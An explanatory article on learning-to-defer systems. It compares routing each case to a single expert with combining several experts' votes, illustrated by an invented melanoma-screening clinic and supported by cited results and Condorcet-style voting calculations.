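# Routing each case to one expert versus combining several experts' opinions

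## What is the difference between routing a case and combining opinions?

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category, such as a photograph of a mole to "melanoma" or "benign". Many organisations that use a classifier let it decide only some cases. A hospital may pass its harder images to a doctor, and a company may pass hard questions from a cheap language model to an expensive one. Researchers call this *deferral*, and they call the person or machine that receives the case an *expert*.

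A *routing* system picks one expert for each case and uses that expert's answer as the decision. A *combining* system collects answers from several experts on the same case and merges them into one decision. The two methods use different information, because routing chooses an expert before anyone has answered, while combining works from the answers themselves. Real systems mix the two, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

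### One image, four designs

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, use melanoma screening as the running example of their survey, and it suits this question well. Imagine a clinic with one classifier and three dermatologists, Dr Ames, Dr Brandt and Dr Costa. A nurse photographs a pink, unpigmented spot on a patient's forearm. Someone or something has to call it melanoma or benign, and a biopsy will later settle the matter. (The clinic and its numbers are invented.)

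In the simplest design, the clinic uses only the classifier. The classifier estimates a 35% probability of melanoma, so the clinic records "benign". No dermatologist sees the image, so there is no review fee.

A clinic that routes its cases adds a *router*, a learned rule that takes the image and outputs which expert should decide. Dr Brandt has a good record on unpigmented lesions, so the router selects Dr Brandt, whose diagnosis of melanoma becomes the decision. The clinic incurs one *consultation fee*, the money, time or effort needed to ask one expert about one case, and does not consult the other two dermatologists.

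A clinic that combines opinions sends the image to all three doctors, who form the *panel* for this case. Dr Ames says benign, while Dr Brandt and Dr Costa say melanoma. In a *plain vote* every member counts equally, so melanoma wins two to one, and the clinic pays three fees. In a *weighted vote* the more reliable members count for more, so Dr Ames could outweigh both colleagues with a strong enough record.

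The remaining design lets the number of dermatologists depend on the case. An ordinary brown mole might go to one or none, and the pink spot to all three. The system can choose the number from the image alone, or it can ask Dr Brandt first and ask another only if the answer leaves enough doubt.

### How a system learns to defer

Developers usually build the router with a method called *learning to defer*, which starts from a table of past cases. In the version in Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick's *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2023), each row holds a case, its true label and every expert's answer. For the clinic, a row is an image, a biopsy result and three opinions. The developers use this table to train a classifier, which turns an image into a label, and a router, which turns an image into a number: 0 for the classifier, 1 for Dr Ames, 2 for Dr Brandt, 3 for Dr Costa. Much of the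 literature calls the router a "rejector", a name from older systems that could refuse a case but not send it to a particular expert.

Training also needs a price for each choice. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest a natural one. If $x$ is the case and $y$ its true label, the cost of deferring to expert $j$ is

$$c_j(x,y) = \alpha_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{expert } j \text{ is wrong on } x] + \beta_j$$

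where the bracket counts as 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. So $\alpha_j$ is the penalty for a wrong answer and $\beta_j$ is the consultation fee, owed either way. If the clinic sets the penalty at 1 and the fee at 0.01, Dr Brandt costs 0.01 when right and 1.01 when wrong. The ratio between the two numbers is a value judgment: this clinic would pay for up to a hundred consultations to prevent one wrong diagnosis. Costs can also vary with the true label, so a missed melanoma can weigh more than a needless biopsy.

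Whoever decides the case incurs the cost. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss of the whole system this way for a single expert. With $J$ experts, a classifier $h$ and a router $r$, it becomes

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[r(x)=j]\,c_j(x,y)\Big]$$

For any one case, the router outputs a single number, so all but one of the formula's terms are zero, and the loss is the average penalty for the decider the router picked.

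Minimising this loss directly is hard because a count of errors changes in jumps, leaving a training algorithm no slope to follow, so developers minimise a smooth stand-in called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. Extended to the clinic, the model outputs five scores, for melanoma, benign, Ames, Brandt and Costa, and picks the highest. In Verma and colleagues' version, each past case raises the score of the true label and of every dermatologist who got that image right. Mao and colleagues multiply each expert's increase by one minus that expert's cost, with costs kept between 0 and 1, so a high fee keeps an expert's score down. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, to the same router as minimising the true loss. That ideal router gives each case to whoever has the lowest expected cost on it.

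Training the classifier and the router together can work better than training them separately. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of patients, where the expert handles the larger group perfectly and the classifier is too simple to fit both. Training the classifier on its own produces a compromise that fits neither group. With joint training, the larger group can be left to the expert and the classifier can fit the smaller one. Separate training also has an advantage, as Punzi and colleagues note, because the classifier can learn from every labelled image, including those that no dermatologist has read.

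The table of past cases is the hardest part to collect. Leitão and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that organisations rarely have every expert's answer on every case. If all $n$ fraud analysts in a team review each deferred case, the team can get through only one $n$th as many cases as it could with one analyst on each. Most records therefore hold one opinion per case, and a manager may have assigned the cases by speciality. Such a record shows how well each expert does on their usual cases but gives little evidence of how they would do on other experts' cases.

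The true label can also be missing. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* that medical imaging often lacks a final pathology result, so they train on a consensus label built from the experts' answers and the classifier's predictions. This is reasonable, but if all three dermatologists make the same mistake, it can enter the table as the true label.

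### Whom to ask, and whose answer to adopt

The loss above implicitly assumes that once the router picks Dr Brandt, the system uses Dr Brandt's answer exactly as given. Choosing whom to ask and choosing what to do with the reply are separate decisions, but routing makes both at once.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) separates asking an expert from adopting its answer. Its example is a weather model that tracks day-to-day changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. The forecast may be well worth its fee to a system that can subtract the bias, even if it isn't worth buying for a system that must adopt it unchanged. In the paper's scheme, the learner chooses one expert, fixes a correction rule before buying the answer, and applies the rule when the answer arrives.

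The same is true of diagnoses. Suppose Dr Costa says "melanoma" for 95% of true melanomas but also for 40% of benign spots, and 20% of the spots Dr Costa sees are melanomas. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "melanoma" raises the probability of melanoma from 20% to about 37%, and an answer of "benign" lowers it to about 2%. Dr Costa's "benign" is therefore much more reliable than Dr Costa's "melanoma". A router that picks Dr Costa accepts either answer as the diagnosis. A combining rule can treat an answer of "melanoma" as evidence, set the probability at 37%, and update it with the next dermatologist's answer.

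The number of experts asked does not by itself show whether a system routes cases or combines opinions. For each case, Zhang and colleagues' system chooses between the classifier alone, any one expert alone, and the classifier merged with any one expert. With three dermatologists that makes seven options, three of which merge opinions even though the system asks only one dermatologist. Conversely, a clinic could ask all three dermatologists and then adopt whatever the most senior one said.

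Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, makes a related distinction between rules that select one participant's prediction and rules that compose a new one. If the dermatologists give probabilities of 20%, 70% and 60%, their average is 50%, which none of them gave. The distinction is less clear when they give only labels, because a simple vote between "melanoma" and "benign" always returns an answer that someone on the panel gave. Voting still differs from routing because it selects an answer after all the experts have responded, while a router selects an expert before any of them has.

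Timing matters because an expert may know things that the image does not show. Dr Brandt, for example, can feel the spot or ask whether it has bled. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) say of deferral in general that when experts use information the system lacks, a model usually cannot replace them by predicting their answers. The router can learn on which images Dr Brandt tends to be right, but it must choose without knowing what Dr Brandt will find out from the patient.

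Moving from one expert to a panel also changes how costs are calculated. *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) extends the deferral loss to the $k$ highest-scoring choices by adding up their individual costs. Suppose the biopsy of the pink spot confirms melanoma. Dr Ames was wrong and the other two were right, so at the clinic's prices the individual costs add up to 1.03. But the vote was correct, so a clinic that counts only wrong final decisions would put the cost at three fees, or 0.03. Under routing the two totals are always equal, because the chosen expert's error is the system's error. For a panel, the designer has to choose which total the system should minimise.

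### Calibration, coverage and correlated errors

A router relies on estimates of how likely each expert is to be right. *Calibration* is agreement between these stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In the example of Verma and colleagues, if the system puts an expert's chance of being right at 70%, the expert should be right on 70% of very similar cases. A router that is calibrated only on average may not distinguish between cases. If Dr Brandt is right on 80% of all images, a router that outputs "80%" for every image is calibrated on average but useless for telling one image from another.

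*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system's own classifier decides alone. If experts are generally better than the classifier and nothing limits their use, a system will learn to send them nearly every case, so Zhang and colleagues build a coverage target into training. Coverage does not measure the experts' whole workload. Two clinics with 80% coverage both defer 20 images in every 100, but the clinic that routes each image to one dermatologist needs 20 consultations, while the clinic that always asks three needs 60. Readers of the wider literature may need to check how an author uses the word, since Punzi and colleagues at one point apply it to the number of cases that the system can defer.

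Experts have *correlated errors* when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose Dr Ames and Dr Costa are each wrong on 10 images in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1 image in 100. But if they trained at the same hospital, mostly on dark lesions, both might tend to miss pink ones. They might then be wrong together on 6 images in 100, with each doctor's own error rate unchanged. Detecting this requires cases that both doctors have answered, not just their individual track records, and most organisations lack such data.

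### Where the ideas come from

Deferral grew out of the *reject option*, which C. K. Chow introduced in work on character recognition in 1957 and analysed further in 1970. Chow's classifier could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong answer. The classifier then answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. Chow derived the trade-off between errors and refusals for a system that knows all the relevant probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that real systems usually do not know them.

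A fixed penalty for rejecting a case doesn't account for how well the person who receives it will judge it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer as a remedy. Suppose a model has low confidence on unpigmented melanomas because it is poor at spotting them. A reject option would send those images to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer itself. Madras and colleagues also proved that the reject option is a special case of deferral in which the outside decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case. Mozannar and Sontag later provided the first consistent surrogate loss for learning to defer on problems with more than two labels.

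These systems had one expert, and researchers extended them to several experts in two ways almost from the start. Keswani and colleagues trained a system that selects a committee for each case, which may include the classifier itself, and combines the members' answers. In 2022, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues instead sent each case to exactly one member of the team, and the 2023 papers by Verma and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues gave that kind of routing a firmer mathematical basis.

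The study of voting and pooled judgment is much older than research on deferral and developed separately. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority decisions by juries in 1785. Work in that tradition mostly studies how to use the answers of a given panel, while most work on deferral studies whom to ask and assumes the system will adopt the answer. Verma and colleagues' paper touches on both. They consider a single expert sensible where every consultation carries its own fee. Where an extra opinion costs almost nothing, they propose a vote by a panel whose size varies with the case.

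## When is one well-chosen expert enough?

When a case is routed to one expert, the quality of the decision depends entirely on that expert. Routing therefore works well if the pool contains someone who is very likely to be right about the case and the router can identify that person before anyone answers.

### The optimal rule

Suppose the clinic's router had the true probability that each candidate would be right about the pink spot. The classifier gives melanoma a 35% probability, so its answer of "benign" has a 65% chance of being right. If Dr Ames is right on 60% of images like this one, Dr Brandt on 80% and Dr Costa on 70%, the router should send the image to Dr Brandt.

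Verma and colleagues proved that this comparison is the optimal routing rule when all mistakes are equally bad and consultations are free. The system keeps the case if its classifier is the likeliest to be right, and otherwise sends it to the expert with the highest probability of being right on this input. If $a_0(x)$ is the classifier's chance of being right on case $x$ and $a_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s, the rule is

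$$r^*(x) = \arg\max_{j \in \{0,1,\dots,J\}} a_j(x)$$

Fees change the rule only slightly. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and expert $j$ charges a fee of $\beta_j$, the router should compare $a_j(x) - \beta_j$ across experts. At the clinic's fee of 0.01, Dr Brandt scores 0.79, still well above 0.65.

The rule uses only each expert's own chance of being right. Given those chances, whether Dr Ames and Dr Costa tend to miss the same melanomas doesn't matter, because each image goes to only one expert. If both find pink spots hard, each one's chance of being right on those images is already lower.

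### Best-router accuracy and the hindsight oracle

A router that always followed this rule would reach the *best-router accuracy*, the average over all cases of the highest chance on offer:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j a_j(x)\big]$$

Many papers compare routers with a more generous standard, the *hindsight oracle*. This imaginary selector chooses after seeing which answers are correct, so it succeeds whenever at least one expert is right. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) explains why a router generally cannot match it. On any one question, a router's expected accuracy is an average of the experts' chances of being right, weighted by how often it picks each one, so it cannot exceed the best expert's chance. If ten models each have an independent 10% chance of being right, every router scores 10% and the oracle scores 65%.

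The experts' individual chances do not even determine the oracle's score. Take two experts who are each right half the time. If they succeed on the same occasions the oracle scores 50%, and if they succeed on opposite occasions it scores 100%. Chen therefore splits the gap between a router's accuracy $q$ and the oracle's accuracy $U$ into two parts:

$$U - q = (R - q) + (U - R)$$

Better routing can shrink $R - q$, but no system that commits to one expert in advance can reduce $U - R$. Chen put $U - R$ at between 0.4 and 5.1 percentage points for a pool of language models on three benchmarks.

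Chen's version of $R$ assumes that the router has access to every model's chance of answering each question correctly. A real router has only the visible features, and if those don't reveal which models are good at what, the best achievable accuracy is lower. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that a large oracle gap shows that right answers exist somewhere in the pool, but not that any rule could find them beforehand. It also cautions that when one router fails, another with better signals might still succeed.

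### Two specialists and a generalist

An invented example shows how much depends on recognising the type of case. Cases come in two equally common types, and each case has two possible answers. Expert A is right on 95% of type-1 cases and 60% of type-2 cases. The percentages are reversed for Expert B. Expert C is right on 60% of both types.

A perfect router sends type 1 to A and type 2 to B, and is right 95% of the time. Now let all three experts vote on a type-1 case, with independent errors. The majority is right if A and at least one colleague are right, or if A is wrong and both colleagues are right:

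$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.05 \times 0.6^2 = 0.798 + 0.018 = 0.816$$

Type 2 gives the same figure, so the plain vote scores 81.6%. The hindsight oracle would score 99.2%, because all three experts are wrong together on only 0.8% of cases.

The vote differs from A's answer only when B and C both contradict A. That overturns a right answer on 15.2% of type-1 cases and corrects a wrong one on 1.8%, so the vote does worse than A alone. Correlated errors would lower its accuracy further. If B and C always gave the same answer, they would outvote A whenever they disagreed with it, and accuracy would fall to 60%.

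Real routers sometimes mistake the type. If the router recognises it with probability $q$, its accuracy is

$$0.95q + 0.60(1-q) = 0.60 + 0.35q$$

This passes 81.6% once $q$ exceeds about 62%. A router that guesses the type by tossing a coin gets 77.5%, the same as sending everything to A. So the router has to be better than chance at telling the types apart, but it doesn't have to be very good.

The result depends on A and B being much better than their colleagues on their own type. Two independent 60% experts who agree with each other have odds of $1.5 \times 1.5$, or 2.25 to 1, in their favour. A specialist outweighs them if the specialist's odds are higher, which means being right more than about 69% of the time. At 95%, the specialist's odds are 19 to 1, and it would take eight such colleagues, all in agreement, to outweigh them. If all three experts were right 60% of the time, though,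 the router would have no better expert to choose and would score 60%, while the vote would score 64.8%.

### How a router estimates who will be right

No real router knows these chances, so it has to estimate them from past cases. The usual training method turns the model's scores, one for each diagnosis and one for each dermatologist, into shares that add up to 100%. The function that does this is called *softmax*. In an ideally trained model, expert $j$'s share is

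$$s_j(x) = \frac{a_j(x)}{1 + a_1(x) + \dots + a_J(x)}$$

For the pink spot, the denominator is $1 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.1$. Dr Brandt's share is 26% and the share for "benign" is 21%, so the system correctly sends the image to Dr Brandt. To turn a share back into a probability, the system divides it by what remains after subtracting all the experts' shares from 100%. Here 32% remains, and 26% divided by 32% gives Dr Brandt's 80%.

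That last step can magnify small errors in the shares. Suppose training leaves Dr Ames's share five percentage points too high, taking those points from the two diagnoses. The remainder shrinks to 27%, and the estimate for Dr Brandt rises from 80% to 95% although Dr Brandt's share hasn't changed. The estimates can even exceed 100%, as Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed for single-expert systems in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022).

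Their alternative, *one-vs-all* training, treats whether each expert will be right on a case as a separate yes-or-no problem. Each estimate then stays between 0 and 100%, and an error in the estimate for Dr Ames does not automatically distort the one for Dr Brandt. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the problem to losses that treat labels and deferral symmetrically, not to softmax itself. They built an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid probabilities.

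Poor calibration sends cases to the wrong place only when it changes which expert ranks highest. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the ranking and the routing stay the same. But if the router estimates Dr Brandt's accuracy at 80% on a kind of image where the true figure is 60%, it will choose Dr Brandt over a classifier that would have been right 65% of the time. When consultations cost money, inflated estimates also exaggerate what the clinic gains by paying for one.

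### Routers tested on several experts

Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, built an early router for several human experts. Later papers often call their method a "mixture of experts", but it combines answers only during training. An allocation system gives every team member a weight, and the training loss scores the weighted blend of everyone's answers, because a blend changes smoothly as the weights change. When a new case arrives, the member with the largest weight answers alone, "on behalf of the entire team".

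Training on a blend of experts and then using only one of them can lead to choosing the wrong expert, and Verma and colleagues argue that this makes the loss inconsistent. In an invented example without a classifier, ten spots look alike to the router. Dr Ames and Dr Brandt are both right on three of them, Dr Ames and Dr Costa on three others, Dr Brandt alone on two, and Dr Costa alone on two. Dr Ames is right on six and the others on five each, so the spots should go to Dr Ames. But the blend scores best with weights of 20% for Dr Ames and 40% for each of the others, because Dr Brandt and Dr Costa together cover all ten spots. The router therefore picks one of the two weaker doctors.

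Even so, the method beat the best single expert on average in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments. Its average advantage was 7.9% on tweets labelled for offensive language, with 2 to 20 simulated experts, and 19.7% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The simulated experts had sharply different strengths. On CIFAR-100, each one identified about 70 of the 100 kinds of object perfectly and guessed on the rest.

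Routing helped much less with real radiologists. The researchers formed four teams, each with a classifier and two radiologists who had read the same chest X-rays. All four teams beat their better radiologist, but only by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. In the team with the smallest gain, the better radiologist would have been right on 96.4% of the images that the router gave to the classifier, which got 97.7%, and on 98.6% of those it gave to the other radiologist, who got 98.8%. When one expert is close to the best on every kind of case, sending all the cases to that expert is almost as good as routing.

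Verma and colleagues compared this method with their own softmax and one-vs-all routers on three tasks: diagnosing skin lesions, classifying galaxies and detecting hate speech. They began with two experts and increased the number to ten, generally adding more capable ones. All the dermatologists were simulated. The weakest guessed at random, several had a speciality such as melanoma, and the strongest was right 80% of the time. For galaxies and hate speech, they started from real human annotations and corrupted some to create weaker experts.

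On hate speech, the three routers performed about equally well. On skin lesions and galaxies, the one-vs-all router was at least as accurate as a single classifier working alone at every pool size, while the softmax router and Hemmer and colleagues' method were less accurate than the classifier at some pool sizes. One-vs-all training also gave the best-calibrated estimates on all three tasks.

Two further simulations used CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs with ten labels. In the first, the pool contained between 4 and 20 copies of the same expert. The average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was about 2 percentage points for one-vs-all and about 4.5 for softmax. Yet with 20 copies, the softmax router made more correct decisions than the one-vs-all router, so better calibration doesn't guarantee better routing. In the second, one expert always guessed while three other experts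 improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on half the labels. As they improved, the softmax router's estimate of the guesser's accuracy generally got worse, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate.

### When extra experts make routing worse

Adding experts can make a system less accurate in practice, although it would not hurt an ideal router, which could ignore the newcomers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When More Experts Hurt*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added simulated dog experts who each specialised in five different breeds. As the pool grew from four experts to twenty, the whole system's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with softmax training and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all training.

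The classifier was *underfitting*, meaning it failed to learn patterns that it could have learned without the experts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the standard loss, which rewards every expert who gets a training case right. Suppose the true label has a probability of 60% and its nearest rival 30%. Under softmax training, the labels and the experts have to share the same 100%. One expert with 80% accuracy shrinks the two labels' shares to 33% and 17%, and ten such experts shrink them to 6.7% and 3.3%. The right label is still ahead, but by so little that a model trained on limited data easily confuses the two.

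The remedy, called PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"), rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right on each training case. The gap between the two labels then stays at least half its original size, however many experts join. On the ImageNet test, PiCCE kept the error between 41% and 43% as the number of experts rose from four to twenty, with either kind of training.

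Liu and colleagues also tested two datasets with real human annotators. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the softmax system's error from 15.2% to 16.7%, while PiCCE's error fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. On Chaoyang, adding annotators raised the softmax system's error from 1.3% to 3.4%. PiCCE's error rose less, from 1.2% to 2.0%, and its one-vs-all version improved.

One-vs-all training did best in Verma and colleagues' tests but worst on ImageNet, so the case for it is less clear. The explanation about shared percentages does not obviously apply, because this method trains on a separate problem for each expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that one-vs-all training also splits the diagnosis itself into unrelated yes-or-no problems, one per label. That weakness may matter more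 on ImageNet, which has many labels, than on a dataset with seven kinds of skin lesion.

Montreuil and colleagues also object that PiCCE can make a small early lead permanent. If Dr Ames and Dr Brandt both diagnose a training image correctly and Dr Ames has the slightly higher score, PiCCE raises Dr Ames's score and lowers Dr Brandt's. Dr Ames then starts further ahead on the next similar image, and the system may never learn to use a rare specialist. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE leads to the ideal router, but their proof assumes that the most accurate expert also adds the most to any group of colleagues. That assumption fails for the ten spots described earlier, because Dr Brandt and Dr Costa cover more cases together than either does with Dr Ames.

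Montreuil and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps softmax for the diagnosis and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no estimate. In their simulations it preserved the rare specialists, and on a set of clothing photographs it beat standard softmax training in all 36 matched comparisons.

Developers can also avoid the problem by training the classifier first and freezing it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study this two-stage design, in which the router treats the finished classifier as one more expert. Adding experts later cannot harm a frozen classifier, but the design gives up the benefits of joint training.

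### Choosing an expert without training a router

All these routers need a large table of past cases that every expert has answered, and adding an expert usually requires retraining the router. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) replaces the trained router with a short calculation.

One system starts with *conformal prediction*, a technique that makes a classifier output a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The developers choose how often the set must contain the true label, say 95% of the time, and use past cases to work out how large it has to be. The system accepts the label if the set contains only one, but if there are several, it looks for the expert best at telling them apart.

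Suppose the clinic's classifier distinguishes seven kinds of lesion and narrows an image down to melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. For each doctor, the system takes the past cases where both the true label and the doctor's answer were one of these two, and calculates how often the doctor was right. Bary and colleagues call this figure *segregativity*. If Dr Ames scores 30 out of 40 and Dr Brandt 36 out of 40, the image goes to Dr Brandt, even if Dr Ames has the better record across all seven lesions. Oddly, segregativity excludes cases where the doctor gave an answer outside the pair, so a doctor's score doesn't drop if they often mistake melanomas for harmless moles.

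Bary and colleagues compared their method with Verma and colleagues' one, in a version that started from an already trained classifier. On skin lesions with simulated experts, the results were close:

| Classifier model | Classifier alone | Best expert | Verma and colleagues, pre-trained | Bary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| VGG-11 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
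| DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Both methods beat the classifier and the best expert by a wide margin. Bary and colleagues' method needed 840 labelled cases per expert, compared with 8,000 for the trained router, but it consulted experts on 32% to 39% of images, compared with 7% to 15% for the router. It therefore partly shifts the experts' work from training to everyday use. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the trained router was slightly more accurate, at about 99.6% compared with 99.2% to 99.5%. Bary and colleagues estimate that the router needs at least 11,000 labelled cases per expert to reliably outperform their method on these photographs.

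The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same true label. A trained router could learn that Dr Brandt is better at pink melanomas than at brown ones, but this method cannot. Trained routers had little opportunity to use that advantage in the experiments, because the simulated dermatologists' skill depended on the diagnosis and not on the individual image, and the researchers generated the CIFAR-10 training answers from each annotator's overall pattern of mistakes. With real doctors whose skill varies from image to image, the trained router might do better.

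### One fee and one decider

Routing also has advantages that don't depend on accuracy. The most obvious is that the clinic pays only one consultation fee per deferred case. In the example with two specialists and a generalist, if a wrong answer costs 1 and each consultation costs 0.01, the router beats the three-person vote once it recognises the type 56% of the time, compared with 62% when consultations are free. At a fee of 0.02, it only has to do slightly better than a coin toss. Verma and colleagues give this saving as their reason for asking a single expert.

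The other advantage is that one identifiable person or model makes each decision. If Dr Brandt calls the spot benign and it turns out to be melanoma, the clinic knows whose judgment to review. After a two-to-one vote, responsibility is harder to assign. Hemmer and colleagues similarly describe one member answering for the team, and Verma and colleagues describe that router as assigning responsibility to a decision maker. Neither paper tests whether having a single decider makes people more careful or mistakes easier to correct. Dr Brandt can answer for the diagnosis, but the clinic has to answer for the router if it sent the image to Dr Brandt when Dr Costa would have been the better choice.

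## How much accuracy can several opinions add?

A panel can be more accurate than any of its members if they make mistakes on different cases, because the members who are right can then outvote the one who is wrong. The exact gain is easiest to calculate when the experts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but it usually shrinks under more realistic assumptions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

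Suppose three dermatologists are each right on 80% of images, with independent errors. A plain vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

One dermatologist is right on 80% of images, and a panel of three is right on about 90%. A panel of five is right 94.2% of the time and a panel of seven 96.7%, so each extra pair of experts adds roughly half as much accuracy as the pair before it.

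These figures are an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives a version in which a panel chooses by majority vote between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. Each member has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others. If $p$ is above 50%, the panel's accuracy rises towards 100% as it grows, and if $p$ is below 50%, its accuracy falls towards zero. When independent experts are each right 40% of the time, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote of five 31.7%.

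A clinic can unknowingly convene a panel of experts who do worse than a coin toss on some of its cases. Suppose 80% of images are ordinary and each dermatologist gets 90% of those right, while the other 20% are deceptive and each dermatologist gets only 40% of those right. Each dermatologist's overall accuracy is then 80%. A majority vote of three is right on 97.2% of the ordinary images and 35.2% of the deceptive ones, or 84.8% overall. Accuracy rises to 85.7% with five experts, then falls to 85.6% with seven and 85.3% with nine. A very large panel would get nearly every ordinary image right and nearly every deceptive one wrong, so its accuracy would fall back to about 80%.

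Moderate panels of about five to seven people are also likely to outperform larger ones on questions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms, according to *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), the Santa Fe Institute's summary of research led by the institute's Mirta Galesic.

### Why a second vote adds nothing

All the panels so far had an odd number of members. With two members, a plain vote needs some way to break ties, and Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, work out what happens if a coin toss breaks them:

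$$p_1p_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\big] = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

When a coin toss settles disagreements, a pair's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. Two 80% experts who err independently are both right on 64% of cases and disagree on 32%. The coin picks the right answer in half of those disagreements, which brings the total to 80%, the same as either expert alone. If the second expert is right only 70% of the time, the pair scores 75%, so the clinic pays an extra fee for lower accuracy than the first expert would provide alone.

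Giving the better expert more weight only restores the accuracy of using that expert alone, because the system then follows that expert in every disagreement. Adding a third expert raises accuracy because a third vote, rather than a coin toss, settles disagreements between the first two. In the 32% of cases where the first two disagree, a third expert with 80% accuracy picks the right side 80% of the time, which accounts for the whole rise from 80% to 89.6%.

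The second opinion does help the clinic see which diagnoses to doubt. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a diagnosis they agree on is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

Two experts can also improve on one if they state how confident they are. Suppose each doctor is sure about half of the images and gets 95% of those right, but only 65% of the other half, which is again 80% overall. If the two doctors' doubts are independent, at least one doctor is sure about three quarters of the images. A clinic that follows the surer doctor is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, or 87.5% in total.

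Unlike votes, numerical estimates can be averaged, and when one is too high and another too low, their errors at least partly cancel. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an exercise that Fuqua professor Jack Soll runs with students. They guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle, which is \$69. A single guess misses by \$45 on average, the mean of two guesses by \$35, and the mean of three by \$30. A two-doctor panel is therefore more useful when the doctors report probabilities, because a clinic can average those but not the diagnoses "melanoma" and "benign".

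### How much each vote should count

When experts differ in accuracy, a plain vote wastes information. For a choice between two equally likely answers and experts with independent errors, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which expert $j$ has the weight

$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman worked through its consequences. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so a vote of "melanoma" multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4, and a vote of "benign" divides them by 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the panel chooses the answer with the larger total. An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weight depends only on the expert's own accuracy,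 so it stays the same when colleagues join or leave the panel.

The table compares three ways of using a panel. Shapley and Grofman supply the panels in the second, sixth and seventh rows.

| Experts' accuracies | Best expert alone | Plain vote | Optimal weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 90% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| 99%, 91%, 88% | 99% | 98.7% | 99% |
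| 98%, 91%, 88% | 98% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 80% | 78.8% | 80% |
| 70%, 60%, 55% | 70% | 67.3% | 70% |
| 70%, 65%, 60% | 70% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

In the five-person panel, the weights let the two strong experts decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, the three weaker experts decide by majority. The weaker experts therefore raise the panel's accuracy, even though they are right only 60% of the time and the strong experts are right 90% of the time. In an unweighted vote, they would lower it.

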